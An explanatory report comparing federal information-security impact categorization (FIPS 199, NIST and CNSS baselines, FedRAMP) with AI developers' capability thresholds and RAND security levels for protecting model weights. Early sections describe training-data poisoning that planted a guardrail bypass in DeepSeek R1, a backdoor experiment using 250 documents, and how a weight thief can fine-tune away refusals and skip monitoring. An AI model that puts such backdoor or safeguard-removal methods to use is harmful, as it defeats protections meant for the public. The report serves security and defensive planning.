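# AI capability thresholds and security baselines, compared with federal impact categorization

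## Two ways to decide how much security a system needs

An organization that runs many computer systems cannot guard all of them to the highest standard, so it needs a rule for deciding which ones get more protection. US federal agencies grade each system by how much damage would follow if someone read, altered or cut off access to its information, then apply the standard set of protections for that grade. Companies that build the most capable AI models instead test what a model can do and strengthen its protection once it reaches a level of ability they described beforehand.

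The federal rule dates from February 2004, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for civilian agencies, published *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). Companies adopted the AI rule much later, and voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to secure their unreleased models. That August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found three detailed company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Its 2025 update lists twelve.

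### What there is to protect

Federal law divides information security into three objectives, all of which apply to an AI model. Under the US Code's *Definitions*, confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to see it, integrity means protecting it from improper change or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access to it.

A developer loses confidentiality when an outsider steals a copy of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The developer's own copy still runs as it did before, but someone else can now run the model too.

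Integrity fails when someone alters the weights or training data without permission. The usual worry is a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a chosen word or phrase. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from that text, which let users bypass its safety guardrails. The researcher did not have to break into the developer's systems, so securing the weights would not have prevented the attack. The paper also cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (learned numbers) with just 250 malicious documents. The leading models are far larger, so applying that figure to them is an extrapolation.

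Availability fails when the people who rely on a model cannot reach it, for instance because an attacker has flooded a data center with traffic. It also fails when a safeguard stops working, such as when the software that monitors for misuse goes down while the model keeps answering. Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives protect availability well, since a developer loses revenue and customers in an outage. This argument is convincing for the service itself but less so for the misuse monitor, because paying customers would not notice if it stopped.

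A single system can need different levels of protection for confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST gives the example of public information on a web server, where disclosure would do no harm but tampering or an outage would do moderate harm. Similarly, once a developer has published a model's weights, keeping copies secret no longer serves a purpose, but a tampered copy could still harm whoever downloads it.

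### Controls and baselines

A control is a specific safeguard, such as requiring two people to approve any access to the weights. Controls can be technical, like encryption, or concern staff and buildings. NIST's catalog of controls is too long for an agency to debate every control for every system.

A baseline, which is a ready-made set of controls for a class of systems, saves most of that work. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) contains three security baselines, one each for low-impact, moderate-impact and high-impact systems. NIST treats them as starting points, and an agency can add, remove or specialize controls if it can defend the change.

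### Why stolen weights matter so much

Most of the AI rule concerns one asset, the model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes them as "large tables of numbers" at the core of a model. Training sets these numbers, which embody nearly everything the developer spent on data, computing and research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By comparison, the report puts the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. At that price, the money that trained GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

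A thief who steals the weights therefore avoids the cost of training the model. RAND lists only two other things the thief needs: computing power to run the model, and its architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, because many employees need to know it and it is small enough for an engineer to memorize. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights.

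The safeguards depend on users needing the developer's permission, which the thief does not need. Some safeguards are separate software on the developer's servers that blocks dangerous questions and answers, monitors accounts, and bans users who misuse the service. A thief who runs a private copy of the model leaves that software out. The developer also trains the model itself to refuse certain requests, but the thief can gradually remove those refusals by training it further on examples in which it complies.

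The best evidence that safeguards are easy to remove comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, says safeguards on such models can be "quickly and cheaply removed". Someone who steals weights has the same freedom as someone who downloads published ones, and the developer cannot recall or repair the stolen copy. In the policy that METR quotes, Magic, a company that builds coding models, says it puts particular emphasis on security because refusals and monitoring generally work only while the company has the model securely in its possession.

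### Capability thresholds

A thief may be able to remove every restriction on a model's use, so the damage from a theft depends heavily on what the model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. In the policy METR quoted in December 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's comparable threshold was the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given them. Both thresholds measure how much help the model adds, so facts that anyone could already look up count for little.

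Developers run evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, typically during training, before release and again after release. They try to draw out the model's full abilities so as not to underestimate it. Most thresholds are written in words rather than numbers. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because the science of assessing these risks is still young and because they can be adapted to different models and settings. However, someone then has to decide whether a set of test scores meets a standard such as "significantly help".

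### The two chains side by side

| Step | Federal agency | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | The information in a system | The measured abilities of a model |
| Asks | How much harm would a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability do? | Has the model reached a threshold? |
| Arrives at | An impact level: low, moderate or high | A security level, or a named set of safeguards |
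| Then applies | The baseline for that impact level, with adjustments | Protection for the weights, and often limits on release and use |

Federal agencies and AI developers both estimate harm, but at different times. An agency estimates it for each system, while a developer estimates it once, when writing the threshold. Google DeepMind, for example, first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines its threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. Staff who later test a new model assess its abilities, and the estimate of harm stays fixed until someone revises the threshold.

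The two methods can lead to different security requirements for the same model. Suppose a city uses a language model with modest capabilities to sort emergency calls. The model would be no use for building weapons or attacking networks, so a developer who looked only at capability thresholds would add nothing to ordinary security. An agency using the federal scheme would rate the model high for both integrity and availability, because people could die if it sorted calls wrongly or stopped working. The scheme assigns a high rating when a failure could cause loss of life.

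A research model that nobody outside the laboratory uses might be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. An outage would barely matter. The developer's tests would reveal the dangerous ability, which would require strong protection of the weights. An agency ought to reach the same conclusion by rating confidentiality high, but only if its staff realized what a thief could do with the weights, and estimating impact does not in itself involve testing a model for dangerous abilities.

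### Harm, attacker and cost

In practice, the harm a failure would do, the likely attacker, or the cost of stopping that attacker can determine how much security a system needs under either method. The chains as drawn make each method look as if it had only one input.

The federal scheme starts with harm because Congress required it to. The US Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* (2014) requires protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. The AI frameworks account for harm through their capability thresholds.

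A high federal impact rating means that a breach would be severe or catastrophic, but it includes no estimate of who might cause one. NIST therefore tells agencies to combine the rating with information about threats and vulnerabilities. NIST also did not design its baselines for insider threats or for advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded intruders who stay in a network after breaking in. An agency that faces either will probably need extra controls. Both are among the dangers that most concern AI developers. Anthropic's policy, as METR quoted it, required one of its security standards to withstand attackers including criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. RAND goes further and defines its security levels entirely by the attacker that each could probably stop.

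Cost also matters in both schemes. The same section of the US Code requires agencies to reduce risk "cost-effectively" to an acceptable level, and NIST lets them weigh cost, schedule and performance when they choose controls. Meta, which is unusually frank about this among the companies, promises to protect models that reach its critical risk threshold from theft insofar as that is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

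The highest security levels can be very expensive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect the techniques behind AI models, which are a separate asset from the weights. Its two highest levels involve isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and some of the measures might be impossible without government help. The paper describes what an organization would need if it wanted to stop a given attacker, but leaves the organization to weigh the costs and benefits and decide whether that level is worth having.

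These considerations often conflict. A developer may judge that theft of a model would be catastrophic, that the most likely thief is a foreign intelligence service, and that stopping it would badly slow the developer's research. If the developer chooses a moderate level of security, an outsider who sees only that level cannot tell whether the developer thought the harm would be small, thought the attacker was weak, or thought the protection would slow research too much. Only in the last case has the developer knowingly accepted a serious risk, and much of that risk falls on other people. RAND made the related point in 2024 that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company.

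### What AI developers might borrow

Federal agencies have two decades of practice with several choices that AI developers are still making, including whether to rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. Most company frameworks focus on theft of model weights, and RAND set integrity and availability aside in its 2024 report while acknowledging that both matter. Rating a model on all three objectives would also account for a poisoned training set or a misuse monitor that has stopped working. It is unclear whether this would change any decisions or only add paperwork.

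When the three ratings differ, civilian agencies use the highest as the level for the whole system, a rule known as the high-water mark. NIST defends the rule by arguing that a breach of one objective usually affects the others. The alternative is to keep the ratings separate and choose controls for each, which avoids paying for strict confidentiality in a system that only needs to stay available.

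The two methods also differ in who can approve exceptions to the baseline. A federal agency must account for every control in its baseline, record why it dropped any, and get a responsible official to approve the decision. An AI company can write down its reasons just as carefully, but unless it brings in outsiders, the people who approve an exception work for the company that would have paid for the control.

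## The federal civilian method: from impact ratings to a baseline

A federal agency setting up a new computer system uses the information the system will hold to determine which of NIST's three security baselines applies. Two mandatory standards govern this process. Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, the 2004 standard on security categorization, sets the rating scale. NIST has not revised it since. FIPS 200, *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), sets the rule for reducing several ratings to one level and requires agencies to use the baseline for that level. Agencies cannot get a waiver from either standard because the underlying law does not provide for one. Neither standard covers classified information or national security systems.

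NIST's *Categorize Step*, a draft guide from January 2009, calls categorization "the most important step" in managing a system's risk because it connects security work to the agency's mission. The impact level also determines how rigorously assessors later test the controls.

### Low, moderate and high

Agency staff separately rate how badly a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could affect the agency's operations, its assets or individuals. NIST defines the three possible ratings as follows.

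| Impact level | Adverse effect | On the agency's work | On assets and finances | On people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | It performs its primary functions, but noticeably less effectively | Minor damage or loss | Minor harm |
| Moderate | Serious | It performs its primary functions, but significantly less effectively | Significant damage or loss | Significant harm, short of death or life-threatening injury |
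| High | Severe or catastrophic | It cannot perform one or more of its primary functions | Major damage or loss | Severe or catastrophic harm, including death or life-threatening injury |

Most of the differences between impact levels are matters of degree. No dollar figure separates a significant loss from a major one, so two careful people could rate the same payroll database differently. The boundary between moderate and high is the clearest, because staff can ask whether someone might die or whether the agency would have to stop doing part of its job. Harm to individuals also includes losing the privacy the law gives them.

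High is the top rating, so a system whose failure could kill one person is rated the same as a system whose failure could kill thousands. This hardly matters to an agency separating payroll systems from air traffic control, but it makes the scale of limited use for comparing the most severe dangers.

### Working out what the system holds

Staff rate a system by first rating each type of information in it, such as budget plans or medical records. *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008), which federal staff call SP 800-60, describes the procedure in four steps: identify the information types, take a provisional rating for each, adjust those ratings, and assign a category and level to the whole system. A second volume contains NIST's catalog of information types, with recommended ratings and the reasons for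 them.

The person responsible for the system, its owner, usually starts from individual pieces of data, because colleagues know those better than they know the catalog of information types. The owner then matches each piece to a type, and how the data is used matters as much as what it contains. For example, an employee's name would fall under one type in a payroll program, where it is used to issue a paycheck, and under another in an inventory program, where it is used to record who has which laptop.

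Some information has no obvious match in NIST's catalog. For example, NIST says an owner can place data about processing patent applications under scientific and technological research, because that entry covers the protection of intellectual property. If nothing fits, the owner writes a new entry, rates it using the FIPS 199 definitions and sends it to the agency's security office for approval. An agency that held the weights of an advanced AI model would probably have to write a new entry, since NIST based the catalog on a federal list of government business functions from October 2007.

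The catalog has changed slowly. NIST asked for comments by March 2024 on a revision that would address privacy better. Slides from NIST's *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026) show that in April 2026 NIST had just released the existing edition of the second volume as a dataset.

### Adjusting the provisional ratings

The recommended ratings are only starting points. For instance, the recommended rating for strategic planning information is low, but the background papers for some federal plans could reveal law enforcement or counterterrorism methods. According to the catalog, confidentiality may then be moderate or high, so the owner has to look at the papers and decide.

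NIST works through a longer example, a system that an agency uses to track whether its other low-impact and moderate-impact systems comply with security rules. It holds four types of information, and the catalog recommends low for all three objectives in every one of them. The owner then makes these changes:

| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Reason for the change |
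|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective action | Low | Moderate | Low | Someone could tamper with the schedule for fixing weaknesses |
| Program evaluation | Moderate | Moderate | Low | The data describe systems that are themselves up to moderate impact |
| Program monitoring | Moderate | Moderate | Low | The data describe systems that directly support the agency's mission |
| Inventory control | Moderate | Low | Low | A fraudster could exploit a list of the agency's systems |

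The owner then considers the system as a whole, because a collection of records can be more sensitive than any single record, and other systems may depend on this one for something critical. In the example, senior leaders rely on up-to-date compliance data, so the owner also raises availability to moderate. The system began with twelve low ratings and ended at moderate on all three objectives, which suggests that the owner's judgment matters at least as much as the catalog.

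The owner uses the system's security plan to record a reason for each change. A senior official, typically the one who authorizes the system to operate, approves the result before anyone selects controls. The owner must revisit the ratings when the system gains new functions, connections or threats, and promptly add controls if the level goes up.

### Calculating the level

An agency writes its ratings as a security category (SC), a set of three pairs. For the compliance tracker it is:

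SC = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, moderate)}

NIST also allows an information type to be rated "not applicable", but only for confidentiality. This rating suits public information, as in NIST's web server example.

A system as a whole must be rated at least low on every security objective, never "not applicable." Even a computer that holds only public web pages has password files, cryptographic keys and tables that direct network traffic, any of which an intruder could use to take it over. Because of this minimum, some disagreements about how to rate information don't change the system's rating. For instance, FIPS 199 treats the confidentiality of an organization's public information as not applicable, while a NIST bulletin published a month later, *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization* (2004), rates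 it low in a similar example.

The agency applies the high-water mark twice. Under FIPS 199 it takes the highest rating for each objective across all the information types, which leaves three ratings for the system. FIPS 200 then requires it to take the highest of those three. If the ratings run in the order not applicable, low, moderate, high, and a system holds *n* types of information, the calculation is:

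- C = max(low, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ), and likewise for integrity (I) and availability (A)
- impact level = max(C, I, A)

Between the two calculations, management can raise C, I or A if the result looks unrealistically low for the system as a whole.

Reducing the three impact ratings to a single level discards a lot of information. Three objectives, each rated low, moderate or high, allow 27 combinations. Only one of them, low on all three, makes a system low-impact. Seven make it moderate-impact, and the other 19 make it high-impact. These are possible combinations, not counts of real systems, but they show how many different security problems can share the label "high".

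### The power plant

FIPS 199 includes a worked example that uses both the floor and management's judgment. A power plant has a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system that controls the distribution of electricity to a large military installation. The system contains live sensor data and routine administrative information.

The plant's managers decide that disclosing the sensor data would do no harm, so they rate its confidentiality impact as not applicable. False or missing readings could do severe harm, so they rate its integrity and availability impacts as high. They rate the administrative information as low on all three.

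| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| Control system, as first calculated | Low | High | High |
| Control system, after management's decision | Moderate | High | High |

The managers raise the system's confidentiality rating from low to moderate. Neither type of information is very sensitive, but a breach might also disclose information about the system itself or how it processes data, so they consider moderate a more realistic rating of the harm.

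FIPS 199 normally does not require agencies to rate a system's programs separately, because NIST assumed, for simplicity, that the ratings of the information would already capture the worst case. Those ratings missed the worst case in the power plant example, and someone had to notice the gap. An AI model may be an awkward fit for the same reason, because its weights are stored like data but behave like a program when run.

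Under FIPS 200, the managers' decision does not change the control system's overall impact level. The system was already high-impact before they raised its confidentiality rating, so it starts with the same baseline. The higher confidentiality rating can still matter later, when the agency tailors the baseline and can consider all three ratings.

### Taking the matching baseline

The impact level determines the baseline. The agency must use every control in that baseline unless NIST's tailoring guidance allows an exception.

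NIST marks the controls in each baseline with an "x" in a series of tables but doesn't give totals. cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map* counts 149 entries in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate and 370 in the high. Secureframe, a compliance software company, gives the same totals. These include control enhancements, which add to or strengthen a basic control. They exclude a further 96 privacy controls and enhancements, because agencies choose those regardless of impact level.

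The largest jump is from low to moderate, where the list nearly doubles from 149 entries to 287. Entries on access control (who may do what on a system) rise from 11 to 39 at that step, and then only to 46 in the high baseline. Entries on audit records grow more between moderate and high, from 16 to 25. Any one of the owner's changes from low to moderate would have been enough to move the compliance tracker to the longer list.

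The totals are only a rough guide to the burden, because one entry may require a written policy and another a second data center. An agency can also often inherit a control, such as guards at the door, from the building or network that houses a system. When NIST wrote the baselines, it assumed a typical office system that is networked, general-purpose, shared by several users, and run by an organization with the staff and money to install the controls. It accepts that some controls may not apply where those assumptions fail.

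### Why the highest rating decides

NIST justifies the high-water mark by arguing that losing one security objective usually means losing the others too. For example, the theft of an administrator password is a loss of confidentiality, but the thief can then use the password to change records or shut the system down. An agency that protected integrity strongly but confidentiality weakly would therefore leave a way around its integrity protections.

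The same reasoning shaped the baselines. NIST does not sort controls by objective, so an agency cannot take strict controls for availability and light ones for confidentiality from separate lists. Many controls would be hard to sort this way because they serve more than one objective. For example, requiring staff to log in with a physical token as well as a password helps protect confidentiality, integrity and availability.

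The argument is weaker when the dependence runs in only one direction. An attacker who floods a public website with traffic makes it unavailable without learning or altering anything. If the site's only high rating is for availability, the agency still starts with strict confidentiality controls under the high-water mark, and its staff must justify removing them. NIST says that a compromise of one security objective affects the others "in most cases", which leaves room for exceptions. National security systems keep the three ratings separate.

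The rule is practical because it reduces 27 combinations of ratings to three levels, so auditors, contractors and other agencies can understand a system's starting requirements from one word. It also errs toward too much protection, which is safer than too little if the agency can afford it.

### Ranking systems within a level

An agency with dozens of moderate-impact systems may still need to know which to protect first. RA-2, the control in NIST's catalog that requires categorization, has an optional enhancement for this, RA-2(1). Under it, an agency splits an impact level into smaller groups, for example dividing moderate-impact systems into low-moderate, moderate-moderate and high-moderate.

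None of the three baselines includes the enhancement, so adopting it is optional. The finer ranking helps an agency decide where to spend money and how to tailor controls, and it can identify systems that an adversary would especially value, but it does not change which baseline a system gets. Because the scale has no level above high, agencies can also use the ranking to distinguish among high-impact systems, although each agency has to create its own criteria for the subgroups.

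### How the method has performed

The best-known test of the federal method is the breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the government's staff records. In 2015 OPM disclosed that intruders had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, including the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The records contain what applicants for security clearances tell the government about their finances, relatives and past conduct, which is obviously useful to a foreign intelligence service.

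In a November 2014 audit, OPM's inspector general found that 11 of the agency's 47 major systems were operating without a valid authorization, the formal decision by a senior official that a system's remaining risk is acceptable. The inspector general advised OPM's director to consider shutting those systems down. The audit also found that none of the 47 systems required staff to log in with their government identity cards.

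A higher impact rating would not have solved that problem. The 2013 edition of NIST's catalog already included multi-factor login (a password plus something else, such as a card) in all three baselines for administrators working over a network, and in the moderate and high baselines for ordinary users. In 2016 the House oversight committee concluded that basic required controls, together with faster use of newer security tools, could have delayed, limited or prevented the theft. OPM failed mainly at installing and checking the controls, steps that come after those governed by FIPS 199 and FIPS 200.

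Other agencies besides OPM were in difficulty. For a 2016 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed 24 large agencies. The 18 that had high-impact systems named foreign nations as the most serious and most frequent threat to those systems. Eleven of the 18 reported a total of 2,267 incidents affecting them in fiscal year 2014, almost 500 of which involved someone installing malicious software. GAO closely examined systems at four agencies, including OPM, and found weaknesses in areas such as access control and patching known flaws.

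Agencies' security programs had not improved much by the end of the decade. GAO reported in 2022 that inspectors general had judged the programs effective at only seven of 23 large civilian agencies in fiscal year 2020.

These figures describe whole security programs, of which categorization is a small part. High-impact systems also attract more attackers, so a large number of incidents does not show that the high baseline is useless. A comparison of similar agencies that do and do not rate their systems this way would settle the matter, but nobody has run one. The record is still evidence against assuming that a well-designed scale produces good security without people to install the controls and auditors to check them. The OPM audit also suggests a strength of the method, which let the inspector general hold the agency to a written standard and identify exactly which systems fell short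 before the public learned of the breach.

### FedRAMP and cloud services

Agencies now rent much of their computing from private companies, which would face the same assessment many times if every agency repeated it. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the government set up in 2011, a cloud provider goes through one assessment at a given impact level. Each agency that wants the service can then reuse the evidence when deciding whether to authorize it.

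FedRAMP starts from NIST's three baselines and adds controls for the cloud. The versions it adopted in 2023 have 156 entries at low, 323 at moderate and 410 at high, compared with NIST's 149, 287 and 370. The additions are modest, but meeting the full list has been slow and expensive. A provider traditionally had to write a long description of how it met each control, hire an independent assessor, and find an agency willing to sponsor it.

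In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced an overhaul called FedRAMP 20x. Providers on the new route show that they meet a shorter list of Key Security Indicators, which describe the security results they should achieve. Where possible, they supply evidence that computers can gather and check automatically. The first pilot covered low-impact services and did not require an agency sponsor. A moderate-impact pilot followed late in 2025.

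The overhaul in these pilots kept the impact levels but changed how a provider proves it meets one. The older approach relied on written descriptions, which can be out of date soon after an assessor reads them, while automated checks can run every day. Automated checks work best on things a computer can observe, such as whether a database is encrypted. They are less helpful for judging whether a company vets its staff properly or would notice an employee copying files.

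AI companies have a direct interest in the change because many sell to agencies through the cloud. In August 2025, FedRAMP said it would prioritize conversational AI services meant for everyday use by federal workers.

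## National security systems: keeping the three ratings separate

The two civilian standards leave out national security systems, which include computers used to handle classified information, support intelligence work, or command military forces and weapons. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body, sets the rules for these systems. It adopted the civilian method of rating information but rejected the high-water mark. A national security system therefore keeps separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and all three affect which controls it needs.

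The current rules are in CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), an instruction known as CNSSI 1253 and dated 29 July 2022. It replaced CNSS's *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2014), which had already dropped the high-water mark. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), a map of military security policy from a Defense Department information center, still listed the 2022 instruction. CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, which runs to August 2026, records no newer edition.

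Staff follow the civilian method until they have one rating for each objective. They then write down all three ratings as letters, in the order confidentiality, integrity, availability, instead of reducing them to a single level. L-H-M means a low rating for confidentiality, high for integrity and moderate for availability.

The 27 combinations that civilian agencies reduce to three levels therefore stay separate, as categories running from L-L-L to H-H-H.

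If a manager wants stricter or looser protection, CNSS requires them to adjust the controls and record the reason instead of changing the category. The three ratings therefore remain estimates of harm.

### How the control table works

CNSS's control table runs to nearly 140 pages. For each control, nine columns show whether it applies at low, moderate or high for each of the three objectives. An "X" marks a requirement taken from NIST's baselines, and a "+" marks one that CNSS added. These six entries show the main patterns:

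| Control | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing exfiltration (unauthorized removal of data), SC-7(10) | All levels | – | – |
| Two-person approval for actions on audit information, AU-9(5) | – | High only | – |
| Alternate processing site, CP-7 | – | – | Moderate and high |
| Encryption of stored information, SC-28(1) | All levels | All levels | – |
| Penetration testing, CA-8 | High only | High only | High only |
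| Threat hunting (searching for hidden intruders), RA-10 | All levels | All levels | All levels |

Staff read down three of the nine columns, one for each letter of the category, and start with every control marked in any of them. If C(c) is the set of controls marked for confidentiality at level c, and I(i) and A(a) are the matching sets for integrity and availability, then:

baseline(c, i, a) = C(c) ∪ I(i) ∪ A(a)

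A high-water mark would replace the separate confidentiality, integrity and availability ratings with the highest of the three. One high rating is enough to require penetration testing whether the ratings are combined or kept separate. The two approaches differ only for controls whose objectives are all rated below the system's highest rating.

The ratings can also change how strictly staff apply a control. CNSS requires a review of system changes every year at low integrity, every quarter at moderate and every month at high. Under a single overall level, a system that needed to be highly available but could tolerate some errors would get the monthly review too.

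The additions marked "+" reflect CNSS's assumptions that insider threats exist in the organizations it covers and that persistent intruders may already be inside their systems. NIST's baselines leave out both insiders and advanced persistent threats. CNSS gives a reason beside each addition, such as "Insider Threat". One addition, preventing exfiltration, is the control in the table most relevant to the theft of model weights, and it is in none of NIST's three baselines.

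CNSS claims only that its baselines provide a minimum, not that they fully address these threats. The baselines also leave out the special handling of classified information, which CNSS covers in an overlay (a ready-made set of adjustments). A high confidentiality rating is therefore separate from a classification marking.

### One system under both rules

Suppose a military unit plans flights using a system that distributes public weather observations. Anyone may read the observations, so confidentiality is low. A false reading could send an aircraft into a storm, so integrity is high. An outage would seriously disrupt operations, but crews could delay flights or use another source, so availability is moderate. These ratings give the system the category L-H-M.

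If a civilian agency ran an equivalent system, its high integrity rating would make the whole system high-impact. The two starting lists would differ in both directions:

| Control | Civilian high baseline | National security system, L-H-M |
|---|---|---|
| Access control for output devices such as printers, PE-5 | Required | Not required |
| Testing the equipment that wipes storage media, MP-6(2) | Required | Not required |
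| Separation of main and backup telecommunications providers, CP-8(3) | Required | Not required |
| Alternate power supply for minimal operation, PE-11(1) | Required | Not required |
| Preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10) | Not required | Required |
| Threat hunting, RA-10 | Not required | Required |
| Two-person approval for actions on audit information, AU-9(5) | Not required | Required |
| Verifying the boot process (checking the software that starts a device), SI-7(9) | Not required | Required |

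The first two controls drop out because confidentiality is low, and the next two because availability is only moderate. Of the 21 entries that drop out of the civilian high baseline this way, 16 concern availability, mostly outage planning and recovery.

CNSS then adds about 200 entries of its own, bringing the weather system to 547, compared with about 370 in the civilian high baseline. The increase comes from CNSS's harsher assumptions about attackers, not from the separate ratings. Applying a high-water mark to CNSS's own table would require 573 entries, so keeping the ratings separate reduces the total by 26, or about 5 percent.

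### Why the saving is small

CNSS gives no totals, but counting the marks in its tables shows that 573 security controls and enhancements apply in at least one category. The count excludes controls required only for privacy and those that an organization applies across all its systems, because neither group depends on the ratings.

Of the 573 entries, 205 serve a single objective (34 confidentiality, 106 integrity and 65 availability), 155 serve two and 213 serve all three. Nearly two thirds serve more than one objective, and a control that one objective requires stays in place even if another objective has a low rating.

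Even controls that serve only one objective often apply at every level. CNSS requires 27 of the 34 confidentiality-only entries at low. One is marking storage media with handling instructions, which NIST requires only from moderate up but CNSS extended to low because of insider threats. Lowering confidentiality from high to low while the other two ratings stay high therefore removes only seven entries.

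| Category | Entries required | Fewer than H-H-H |
|---|---|---|
| H-H-H | 573 | 0 |
| L-H-H | 566 | 7 |
| L-H-M | 547 | 26 |
| H-H-L | 528 | 45 |
| L-L-H | 493 | 80 |
| L-L-L | 357 | 216 |

The reduction is larger when two ratings are low. The L-L-H row fits a public website that must stay online but holds no information that is secret or especially sensitive to error. It requires 493 entries, 80 fewer than a high-water mark would. Even L-L-L requires 357 entries, more than twice the 149 in the civilian low baseline and close to the number in the civilian high baseline.

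These counts weight every entry equally, which understates some savings. A second telecommunications provider or an alternate power supply can cost far more than another training module, and the weather system doesn't automatically need either of those higher-availability measures. It still needs an alternate processing site, one of the most expensive items, because CNSS requires one at moderate availability.

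### Reasons and costs

CNSS says that keeping the ratings separate makes the assignment of controls more specific and reduces "the need for subsequent tailoring", which means adjusting a baseline to fit a particular system. It gives no figures for how much tailoring this avoids.

The argument is still reasonable. A civilian agency can also remove controls that its lower ratings do not justify, but its staff must identify them system by system. CNSS has already done this work for all national security systems. Two agencies with L-H-M systems start from the same list, and neither has to justify omitting a control that CNSS did not assign to that category.

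Sorting controls by objective still involves debatable judgments. CNSS assigns multi-factor login to confidentiality and integrity but not availability, although an intruder with an administrator's password could shut a system down. The choice has no practical effect because CNSS requires the control at every level of the other two objectives. If a table required fewer controls at the low level, a similar choice could leave a system rated high for availability and low for the other two objectives without a safeguard it needed.

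Staff can look up any of the 27 categories in the same nine columns, but comparing systems is harder. Civilian levels are ordered, so an auditor knows that high includes everything in moderate. L-H-M and H-L-M can't be ranked this way, because each requires controls that the other does not. An agency that wants to reuse another's security work has to compare all three ratings, and perhaps the individual controls, before relying on it.

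The arrangement may also change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026) rescinded the 1990 directive that gave CNSSI 1253 its authority and re-established CNSS under new rules. It gave the committee 90 days to review all its existing instructions and another 90 to rescind or harmonize them where needed, so the final deadline is in early December 2026.

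The new policy allows CNSS to adapt NIST's baselines, so the separate ratings could remain. NIST's standards apply as a minimum wherever CNSS has not specified otherwise, so if CNSS withdrew the instruction without replacing it, national security systems would presumably have to use the high-water mark.

### The Defense Department's cloud impact levels

The Defense Department also uses the term "impact level" for the cloud services it buys, but on a different scale. Its levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6, because the department merged levels 1 and 3 into their neighbors. They sort systems mainly by how sensitive the information is:

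| Cloud impact level | Typical information |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified information that needs little protection from disclosure |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy requires the government to protect |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

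Level 4 therefore identifies the kind of information a provider may host, and is not a midpoint between low and high harm. It doesn't specify how long the service can be down. The department largely leaves availability to the contract for each service.

The weather system belongs at Level 5 because it is an unclassified national security system. Its observations are public, so sensitivity alone would suggest Level 2.

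## RAND's security levels: rating protection by the attacker it stops

The federal schemes start from the harm a breach would do, while RAND's 2024 report on model weights starts from the attacker. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each level would probably stop. The scale is now common in discussions of AI developers' security.

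The scale is based largely on expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

### Five classes of attacker

The attacker classes are called operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. They describe operations, so the same intelligence agency might run a routine theft at OC4 and its most important one at OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who reused the scale in RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, reprinted the definitions, which set a rough ceiling for each class:

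| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
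| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100, with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public expertise | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades, and state powers |

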